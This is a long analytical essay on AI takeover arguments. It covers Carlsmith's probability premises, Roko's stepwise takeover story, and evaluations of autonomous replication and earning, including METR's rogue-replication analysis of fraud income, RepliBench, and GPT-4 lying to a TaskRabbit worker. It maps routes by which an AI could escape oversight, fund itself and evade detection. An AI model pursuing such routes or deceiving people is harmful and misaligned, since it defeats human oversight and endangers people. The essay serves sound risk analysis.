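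Epoch stressed that its 7 million workers could do only tasks that models can already perform, and that the world's working population is about a hundred times larger. But they could still matter a great deal if they concentrated on one field. The leading AI companies had perhaps 10,000 employees between them in 2025, so even a fraction of the 7 million copies working on AI research would outnumber them. If those copies made AI better at a wider range of tasks, the result could be the intelligence explosion that Good described.

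### Would the copies act together?

All of these headcounts put every AI on one side and every human on the other. Karnofsky was open about this, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate against humanity, and consider what would happen next.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If half of 300 million copies turned against people and the other half stayed loyal, the attackers would face an equal number of AIs, plus the human population and nearly all of its equipment, so numbers would favour the defenders. This is close to Hanson's objection that a hostile AI would have to contend with other AIs of similar ability.

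Karnofsky replied that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if their AIs had more in common with one another than with their owners. He compared the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on their own but quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. The comparison explains how a long quiet period could end suddenly. It does not show that AIs would form a single side, and human revolutions often split into factions.

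Amodei gave a more specific reason for concern. People differ enormously from one another, but AI companies use similar training methods, which might fail in the same way everywhere. Most of the world's AIs might also descend from a very small number of base models. He added that loyal AIs might not be able to protect people if the technology favours attack over defence, in which case even a small share of misaligned copies would be dangerous. This last scenario requires a weapon that defenders cannot stop in time, but not large-scale cooperation among the copies.

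A large group of conspirators would also struggle to keep a secret if its members acted independently. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of telling people about the plot, the chance that none of them told would be about 37% with a million copies and less than 0.01% with ten million. But copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same weights. The similarity that could make them all fail together may also lead them all to keep quiet.

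Identical weights may not produce a common goal. Two copies, each trying to complete its own task, may compete for the same chips, just as two people with identical ambitions may compete for the same job. Amodei also doubted that models pursue one coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike personas from their training text, and that the same model can behave differently in different circumstances. Such a model might cooperate with its copies in one setting and report them in another.

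Carlsmith thought that copies of an AI might coordinate and share information much better than human groups do, and that even AIs with fairly different goals might work together against people. He listed such coordination as an advantage AIs could have, without assuming that they would have it.

The problem is different if people are cautious and build very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that got hold of enough computing power could fill it with copies of itself, and would not have to win over AIs that other companies had trained. Such computing power exists today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than the leading developers' models. The owners of that computing power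 are using it, though, and would have reason to notice if it stopped doing their work.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Karnofsky asked what would happen if AIs attacked. A year earlier, Carlsmith had tried to estimate how likely the whole course of events was. He split it into six premises and gave each one a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply them to get the overall probability. Every premise concerns events by 2070, and "such systems" in the premises means AIs with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

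| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
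| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The numbers were his own judgements, and he warned readers not to take them too seriously. He gave premise 5 only 40% because an AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from controlling the world. He thought people might well contain the early failures and respond with recalls, new laws or international bans.

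The product is sensitive to modest changes in the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5% to 12%, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether premise 4 deserves 55% or 75%, yet differences of that size across the premises separate a remote danger from one of the largest humanity faces. The premises with low probabilities have the most influence. Adding ten points to a premise at 40% raises the product by a quarter, compared with an eighth for a premise at 80%.

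Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own pessimistic and optimistic figures and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He said even his central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing a new figure for each premise. The first two premises now look more likely to be true than he judged them in 2021, because companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both were certain and the other premises kept their 2021 probabilities, the total would be 9.9%. In his November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to AIs that seek power, so it is not a straightforward update of the earlier figure.

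Splitting a forecast into steps can distort the answer. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. When judging a later premise, people may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones have come true. For example, by the time AIs had done a trillion dollars of damage, the world would already have failed to act on many warnings, which is a reason to expect it to go on failing. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises being true. Carlsmith tried to correct for people's reluctance to give high probabilities by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. This also gave about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the agreement is not independent support.

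Other people assigned very different probabilities to the same six premises. Reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They gave premise 5 a probability of 5%, compared with his 40%, and their overall estimate was 1%.

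Karnofsky's argument bears mainly on premise 5, which concerns whether AIs that tried to take power would succeed. If he is completely right and success is certain, Carlsmith's 5% estimate becomes about 13%. The rest of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build AIs that try to take power.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total of any reviewer, thinks the case fails here. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that its leading defences support only weaker versions of the claim, which are not enough to show that AIs would disempower humanity. In his earlier review, he put premise 3 at 0.1%. Combined with Carlsmith's other numbers, that gives a total of about 0.01%, which would rise only to 0.03% even if an AI workforce were certain to win.

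## 2023: sceptics ask for a concrete scenario

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring the argument about AI and extinction had reached people who had never heard of Carlsmith's premises. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the largest models for six months. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that a pause was far too little. Several well-known writers answered that they could not see how a computer program would kill everyone.

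### What the sceptics said

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, took the worry more seriously than most sceptics. Aaronson (2023) thought advanced AI might eventually need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. But he wrote that the story that starts with training GPT-5 and ends with the sudden death of all life had "a few too many gaps". He could imagine ways to fill them, but he could equally imagine GPT-5 leading to a better world, and he had no reason to think the first outcome a thousand or a million times likelier.

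In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He later joked, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he had taken the geometric mean (about 2.2%) of the 50% that his friends in the AI safety world considered sane and the 0.1% that his other friends did. Much of his scepticism concerned an AI's motives. He found it hard to believe that an AI could master human moral philosophy and never use it to question a goal such as making paperclips.

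Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, said on Twitter that he had read the literature on AI doom and saw no pathway from AI to extinction. In a 2017 column, he had pointed out that apocalyptic predictions have never come true. This is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would survive to note a correct prediction. He made a fuller case in 2024 in *Skeptic*'s *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. He gave seven reasons there, but did not identify a step in a physical attack that would fail. Most of the reasons are again about motive, for example that AIs will lack the urge to dominate that evolution gave to humans. He also expected AI to improve in small steps, giving people time to notice a problem and reprogram the system.

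The economics writer Noah Smith did look at the physical steps. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he listed six ways humanity could die fairly quickly, including nuclear war, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked how a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cause them. He argued that nobody would let a chatbot's text decide a nuclear launch, and that robots do not act on text. A chatbot might help terrorists find instructions for a weapon, but so might a search engine. It might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already do that, and its first bizarre instructions would put everyone on guard. Smith concluded there was "no plausible mechanism". He allowed that AGI might kill us all, but thought LLMs were not AGI and perhaps not even a step towards it.

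The claim about robots became outdated fastest. In the same month, researchers at Google described PaLM-E, a language model that took in camera images and planned a robot's actions. On persuasion, Smith argued that if a fanatic could talk someone into releasing a weapon, humanity was going to die sooner or later anyway. But how much later matters a great deal. Suppose human fanatics alone create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, which comes to about 10% over a century. If AI made such a catastrophe ten times as likely each year, the chance over the century would be 63%.

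### Roko's answer

On 4 April 2023 a writer using the name Roko replied to all three sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, which also appeared on LessWrong. (Skynet is the military AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.) Roko thought earlier replies, which relied on nanotechnology and other "magical" technologies, were probably wrong because an AI would not need such things to end the world. Roko argued that fairly straightforward improvements to drones, robots, cyberweapons and other familiar weapons would be enough to kill huge numbers of people, and that the real danger was an AI strategist able to direct many of these weapons at once.

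In the story, the AI starts as a profitable adviser to the company that runs it, which keeps it secret. Meanwhile, the AI breaks into rival developers' systems and installs copies of itself. It persuades one of these developers to build robots, and within a few years the great powers rely on them for their economies and armies, perhaps because of a war the AI has engineered. By then people need AI to tell them what is happening, so the AI can show them whatever it chooses. It uses the robots to attack people only once the economy can run without human workers, and Roko considers reaching that point the hard part.

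This route avoids many of the difficulties in Bostrom's scenario. The AI does not need a secret factory, because its customers pay for the robots and install them. It does not need a fast takeoff either. Roko says the events could take 20 years, as long as people keep competing with one another and giving more control to systems they do not understand. However, people would also have that time to discover the plot.

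Roko accused the sceptics of putting the human state "on a pedestal", as earlier sceptics had done with the human brain when they doubted that a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The comparison is only partly fair. Developers got machines to converse by adding computing power and data, but an AI cannot overcome a state's soldiers, buildings and stores of food with computing power alone.

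### The Aztecs and the chimpanzees

Roko supports the story with three comparisons. One is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a small force with ordinary advantages, such as steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease, brought down an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital and killed hundreds of them. Cortés took the city in 1521 with the help of many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other Indigenous states that had their own quarrels with the Aztecs.

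Those allies are the most useful part of the comparison. They did not have to share Cortés's goals to fight on his side, and a government might similarly accept an AI's help against a rival without asking about its other goals. The comparison is less useful for judging what intelligence can do, because the Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They had better weapons, and ships that could bring reinforcements, whereas the AI in the story has superior intelligence and no equipment of its own. The conquest also did not end in extinction. Disease and colonial rule killed most of the population of central Mexico over the following century, but more than 1.5 million Mexicans still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

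Roko's comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show that a more capable species can nearly wipe out another without trying to. People have killed chimpanzees mainly by clearing forests, poaching and spreading disease, even though killing them is illegal. (Roko calls chimpanzees critically endangered, but the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered and only the western subspecies as critically endangered.) The comparison makes it plausible that an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of its own projects. But chimpanzees never designed humans, supplied their food or had the power to switch them off, so the comparison fits the end of Roko's story, when the AI has its own economy, much better than the beginning.

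### The damage that software has done

The comparison in the post's title is the best documented. Stuxnet is the clearest case of software being used to break machinery deliberately, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid is the best-known case of attackers using software to cut off electricity. For scale, the table also includes the North American blackout of 2003, which was an accident.

| Event | Physical damage | People affected | Recovery |
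| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges at one plant | No reported injuries | Iran replaced the machines within about a year |
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Loss of some control equipment at substations | About 225,000 customers without power; no reported deaths | Power back in one to six hours; control systems impaired for months |
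| North American blackout, August 2003 | Little lasting damage | About 50 million people without power | Two days in most places, four in some |

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated the Stuxnet figure from United Nations inspectors' counts of the centrifuges. Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during 2010 despite the losses. In Ukraine, crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Customers went without less than a thousandth of the electricity the country uses in a day.

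The accident did far more harm than either attack. In 2003 a fault in alarm software left operators at an Ohio power company unaware that their lines were failing, and the failures spread across eight American states and Ontario. A later study of death records estimated that about 90 additional people died in New York City.

Software can therefore break equipment and contribute to deaths, but these attacks fell many orders of magnitude short of threatening humanity. People repaired the damage each time, in hours or months, which is the main reason to doubt that a single large cyberattack would permanently disempower anyone.

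However, the low toll partly reflects the attackers' aims. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which were trying to delay a nuclear programme without starting a war. Western governments blame Russia for the attack in Ukraine, which looked more like a warning than an attempt to kill people. An attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would have chosen different targets, so these cases do not show the most harm a cyberattack could do.

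Roko was at least as interested in how Stuxnet deceived people. For months, the false readings kept technicians at one plant from understanding what was wrong. In June 2010, a security company in Belarus found the worm on a customer's computers. The AI in Roko's story has to fool experts in every major country for years, including people it does not know are looking.

Some readers of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* thought Roko's story was still too elaborate. One, who lived in China, wrote that nearly everything there depended on an internet connection, and that losing it for a few weeks would do serious harm. Another suggested that sabotaging food production and transport might be enough to bring down governments, and that the scattered survivors would then pose no threat to an AI. Whether that would work depends on how quickly people could restore the services. Ukraine's crews restored power quickly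 because their substations still had manual switches. A country that removes its manual controls to save money would take longer to recover.

### Could people keep control of the machines?

The reader who insisted that a set of numbers is harmless also thought governments should regulate the dangerous equipment, not intelligence. Smith gave similar advice in 2023. He wanted the most dangerous weapons to have safeguards that could withstand human error and madness, and thought these would also protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

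This is a good plan for nuclear weapons, which are few, expensive and under guard. It is harder to apply to cars, delivery drones and factory robots, because there are millions of them and their owners want them online, since that makes them useful. A government could require a manual override in each one, or forbid a single company from sending software to all of them at once. Rules like these would make Roko's ending much harder to reach, even if some owners ignored them.

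The difficulty with Roko's story is that people choose to give up control. They do so gradually. Each company or army gives its AI a little more authority because the ones that refuse fall behind, and every step may pass its tests. Shermer quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought it absurd that humans could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, but nobody in the story makes that decision. Turning the system off also becomes more disruptive at every step, and another reader pointed out that engineers already design large software systems to keep running when parts of them fail.

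So the objection holds if governments act before they depend on the machines and if rival powers accept similar limits. Roko partly agrees, writing that people could more easily cooperate and restrain AI development if events moved more slowly.

### Would rival AIs stop it?

The same critic expected that "my good AI will stop your bad AI". Hanson had made a more general version of this argument in 2008, and Karnofsky had answered that the AIs might side with one another. Roko gives two more specific reasons why other AIs might not protect people. A misaligned AI could secretly replace its rivals with copies of itself that still look independent. Or it could bargain with them, since very capable AIs might be better than humans at making promises that others can rely on.

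Secret replacement would be difficult for the AI. It would have to break into the best-defended companies in several countries, change models that their engineers study every day, and avoid being noticed by any rival AI watching the same networks. If there were six such companies, and each independently had a 20% chance of noticing, the AI would escape detection about a quarter of the time. A single discovery might alert the other companies. A much more capable AI could have better odds, but the argument would then depend mostly on that greater capability.

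Bargaining among AIs needs less secrecy, but the AIs would have to want something they could get only by working against people. An AI that can make reliable promises to other AIs might also be able to make them to humans, who could offer it a share of the future without a war. Neither side has much evidence about which agreements such systems would reach.

### Starting with a vastly superior AI

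Roko openly assumes an AI that is already far cleverer than any person and wants to kill everyone. Roko therefore answers a different question from the ones Aaronson and Smith had asked. As one reader noticed, Aaronson's doubt was specifically about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI released both in 2025, and nothing like the sudden end of all life followed. Smith was writing about the chatbots of early 2023, and had already accepted that a true AGI might be deadly.

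Another reader suspected that many sceptics who say "an AI couldn't kill us" really mean that no AI will be clever enough, or that none will want to. Shermer's seven reasons fit that description well. An account of drones and robots won't persuade someone whose real doubt is whether an AI would want to kill us.

People who accept the assumptions often defend them with an analogy to chess. A beginner who plays Garry Kasparov can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of his moves, so they argue that we should not need to know an AI's plan to expect it to win. The analogy works when both players start with the same pieces. Chess programs can now beat most club players in fast games even after giving up a queen, so skill can also make up for a large disadvantage. But even the best player cannot win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. An AI that exists only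 on a supercomputer starts with hardly any means of acting in the physical world, and most of Roko's story is about how people give it more.

### Forecasts and sketches of what is possible

A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* explained why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. The commenter distinguished forecasting, which estimates how likely something is, from exploratory engineering, which works out what would be possible under stated assumptions. A good forecast may rest on experience that is hard to put into words, whereas an exploratory sketch should be easy to follow and check, even if almost nobody expects its assumptions to hold.

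In 1903, for example, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space. He did not predict who would build one or when, and his calculation would have been correct even if nobody ever had. An engineer could refute it only by finding a mistake in the physics or the arithmetic.

A sketch is the right reply to a claim that something is impossible. If Smith had claimed that no AI of any kind could end humanity, one workable route would have proved him wrong. But Roko's sketch is much less exact than Tsiolkovsky's. It names stages without establishing that an AI could complete each of them, so it makes disempowerment easier to imagine but does not show that it is possible.

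Aaronson had already said that he could imagine the catastrophe. He wanted to know why it was likelier than a good outcome, and a vivid story cannot show this. As Yudkowsky had warned, adding details to a story can make it more convincing but less probable. For example, if a story has six steps, each with a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do, the whole story has about a 12% chance of happening.

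Defenders of such stories reply that there are many routes and the AI needs only one. Ten routes with a 12% chance each would give it a 72% chance of success if they were independent, but they all require a misaligned AI that is capable enough and escapes notice. If the chance of that is only 10%, the total cannot be more than 10%, however many routes people think of. Showing that one route is blocked also gives little evidence about the others, so settling whether the drones would have knives or guns, both of which Roko mentions, hardly changes the overall probability.

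### What the sceptics have said since

Aaronson has moved furthest towards the people he disagreed with. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his longtime collaborator Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post with the same title, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, and that the least he could do was update his views. He had not accepted their whole case, and was about to debate Soares on whether high intelligence in an AI could be combined with any goal. In February 2026 Aaronson hosted Soares for a talk at the University of Texas at Austin.

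In a later post, Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most cautious colleagues would have called it wildly implausible for a superintelligence to take over without warning. They would have said that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. His current view is that position, updated to account for these things having happened.

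How much the warning signs should raise someone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely those signs were in a world not heading for extinction. Aaronson's estimate in 2023 was 2%. If a world heading for extinction would certainly show the signs, and a fifth of other worlds would too, seeing them raises that estimate to about 9%. If four-fifths of other worlds would show them, it rises only to 2.5%. The signs also leave gaps in the causal story, since an agent that breaks out of containment still has to find a way to hurt people.

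Shermer kept to his earlier position in his 2024 essay. In a more recent Skeptic podcast episode, *Are We Building a God?*, he asks the writer Robert Wright whether human extinction is a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism". It is a fair question for an interviewer, but we can't tell from it whether his own answer has changed.

As late as December 2025, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith expected a superintelligence to live peacefully alongside people. Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, he wrote that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands. When readers asked what had happened, Smith (2026), in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, admitted that his pet rabbit had been ill and he had been in a bad mood. But he had also become more worried that AI could kill people, because he saw what he had missed in 2023. He had treated language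 models as chatbots, which can only talk, and overlooked that code is also a language and that a model could learn to write and run programs with little human help. He discussed how agents had helped change his mind in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira.

Smith still thinks a robot uprising is some way off, because for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world. His greatest fear is a human terrorist who uses AI to make biological weapons, which would not require a misaligned AI. He places a failure of farm machinery between the two. Nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, and AI may soon write all of it. Smith thinks the whole human population would begin to starve within weeks if an AI disabled that software.

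That is probably too fast. World stocks of grain would last three or four months at normal rates of use, though China holds a large share of them. Many farmers in poorer countries also work by hand or with simple machines. Smith himself expects people could call in another company's AI to repair the software, unless the AIs colluded or the attacker locked everyone out. He is less confident about his old advice to make dangerous systems safe against human error. He now expects competition to push people out of any process where a machine can do the work and check the result, including in laboratories where people are the main safeguard.

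## 2023 to 2026: tests of copying, earning and hiring

Researchers began testing AI models on individual steps of the scenarios that writers were still debating. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. The team wanted to find out whether the model could replicate autonomously. Later that year, ARC Evals became an independent organisation called METR.

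### GPT-4 and the twelve tasks

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) detailed METR's early tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. To qualify, an AI would have to make money, use it to get more computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and notice when a plan was failing and try another. The researchers did not require the AI to steal its weights from its developer, since a thief or a leak could put them within its reach.

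The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. Harder ones included installing a small language model on a rented server and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university login. The researchers intended all twelve to be easier than surviving unaided in the real world, so an agent capable of surviving there should have passed most of them. In 48 runs, the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

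The agents often made sensible plans and then failed at the first real difficulty. In one attempt to get the student's login, the agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name. Agents also often failed to open accounts with email providers and other web services, so the researchers supplied accounts for most of the tasks.

People helped in other ways too. Overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world, and sometimes simulated the result instead of allowing the action. When a model refused on ethical grounds, they overrode the refusal, because they were measuring what it could do rather than what it was willing to do. They overrode refusals ten times in the run against the student, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

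The best-known episode from this period appears in OpenAI's account of GPT-4's safety testing. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions in a browser, because the model could not operate one itself. Many news reports left out this help. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a convincing lie, but not that it could hire someone without help.

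Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from able to replicate by themselves. But they did not think their tests could rule out this ability in models trained with about 100 times as much effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models during training.

### METR's 2024 analysis: could rogue copies pay their way?

If a later model could do all of this, it would still need an income, somewhere to run, and a way to avoid being shut down. METR examined these three problems in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), which considered AI agents that operate outside anyone's control and multiply until they can do the work of thousands or millions of people. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to this.

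METR looked at how much AI agents could earn from fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay them. It estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in reported losses from such fraud in 2023, and 5% of that is about $145 million.

Renting an H100 chip cost very roughly $2.50 an hour in 2025, or about $22,000 a year, so $145 million would rent about 6,600 chips for a year. At the ratio of workers to chips in Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, AI copies running on those chips could do the work of nearly 100,000 people. Running enough copies to do the work of a million people would cost about $1.5 billion a year, or half of all the losses the FBI recorded.

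The 5% share is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Agents would have to take business from experienced criminals, and banks would probably tighten their checks as losses rose. But the agents could spread their efforts over many kinds of fraud, and they could do serious damage with far fewer than a million workers.

Rogue agents have no legal identity, which makes it harder for them to buy or rent chips, but METR thought they could still get large numbers through less legitimate channels. The news summary *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR also thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down many small, hidden groups of computers. This is plausible for copies that stay in small, scattered groups, but less so for a population trying to grow quickly, because buying thousands of chips and using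 megawatts of electricity attracts attention. Scattered chips are also poorly suited to training a more capable successor, because training works best when the chips have very fast connections to one another.

METR nevertheless decided not to prioritise a formal danger threshold for rogue replication, because it thought that measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt was more urgent. Its more recent work has followed those priorities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve. This weakens the hope that tests would show when a model becomes able to survive by itself.

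### RepliBench and later tests of copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, continued to study replication as a separate subject. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, copying them to new computers, and running there for a long time.

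The Institute tested five leading models. They could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model weights when security was simple. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and other companies use and setting up copies that would last. The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the Institute used only the hardest version of each task. The Institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating by itself, but that they were improving quickly.

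These scores count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%. A model could therefore reach the 50% mark on a task that it fails about 14 times out of 15.

Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the consequences of failure. An agent can try again if a program fails to start, but if it fails a bank's identity check, the bank may block the account and tell the police. In that case, the agent's chance of success on the first attempt matters much more.

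The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The Institute had not seen any model try to replicate without being asked, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Some laboratory results look more alarming than this because the tests were easier. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The weights were already on the computer, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. The result is good evidence that copying is routine computer administration once an AI has its weights and enough hardware, but it is little evidence of whether an AI could get either of them.

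An AI inside its developer's data centre already has both nearby, and it does not have to pay rent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active investigation, or make one that would withstand a determined response. A small one would last only if it moved its copies elsewhere or avoided suspicion while they stayed.

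*Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic was warning that models were close to being able to copy themselves to new hardware and keep themselves running without human help. The warning covered small devices as well as data centres. *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated fully independent replication. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so an AI that fits on a cheap device would probably be much less capable than the ones in Roko's or Karnofsky's stories, though it could still be a serious nuisance as a computer worm.

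Agents have also crossed security boundaries outside deliberate replication tests, most famously in the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) points out that AIs have now broken out of test environments and into other people's computers, but that full escape is still hypothetical. A fully escaped AI would have to keep itself running, and it would need money to do that.

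### Doing freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on whether AI agents could earn money honestly. The researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and video games. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. The average fee was $632.60, but half of the projects cost $200 or less. The researchers gave agents the client's original instructions and files. Trained evaluators then compared the results with the freelancer's work, and passed an agent if a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least as good.

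In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects. Across all the agents, nearly half of the work was of poor quality, more than a third was incomplete, and 17.6% included corrupted files. One common failing was to submit a video that was far too short, such as eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The scores then rose quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

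Part of the rise between 2025 and July 2026 came from better test conditions. The Center gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for changes. The later scores are still relevant, because an AI trying to earn money would benefit from the same tools.

### Income against the computing bill

The published figures allow a rough estimate of whether freelance work would pay for the computing it uses. The Center capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them. An agent that attempts a project with fee *F* and succeeds with probability *p* has an expected income of *pF*, so it makes a profit on average if *pF* is more than the computing cost.

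| Success rate | Fee | Expected income per attempt | Left after $50 of computing | Left after $150 of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $632.60 (mean) | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $200 (median) | $32 | −$18 | −$118 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $632.60 (mean) | $261 | $211 | $111 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $200 (median) | $83 | $33 | −$67 |

On these figures, an agent that spent the full $150 on every project would have lost money in July and made money in November, provided it could get projects at the average fee. It would probably spend less. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's average cost on a set of difficult programming tasks as $6.72 at one of its high settings and $44.70 at the highest, though freelance projects may need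 more work than those tasks.

The table assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones. That was not true in 2025, when Manus completed 2.5% of projects but earned only 1.2% of the money available ($1,720 of $143,991). If Fable 5.2 had the same bias towards cheap projects, its expected income would fall to about $125 per attempt, which would not cover $150 of computing. The Center found in July that success rates were no longer lower for projects that take people longer, so the bias may have disappeared.

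A rogue copy would have to rent chips rather than buy tokens from Anthropic. If a large model needed 16 H100s at $2.50 an hour each, the rent would be $960 a day, and about four attempts a day at the average fee would cover it. Sixteen chips could run many copies of a model like GPT-5 at once, so the agents would have far more working time than they needed. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

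Finding clients looks much harder. Even in 2025, attempting all 240 projects would have cost about $560 in computing, at an average of $2.34 each, against Manus's $1,720. But no real client would keep hiring a freelancer who failed 39 jobs out of 40. The freelancers that the researchers recruited had completed 89 previous jobs on average, while a new account has none. The projects also excluded any work that required talking to the client, and no agent had to win a contract or prove its identity to get paid.

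An agent would also have to know when its work was bad. The Center found that agents tended to overrate their own work. When it built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the humans passed 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it also submitted a 3D model so crude and misshapen that a client would have noticed as soon as they opened it.

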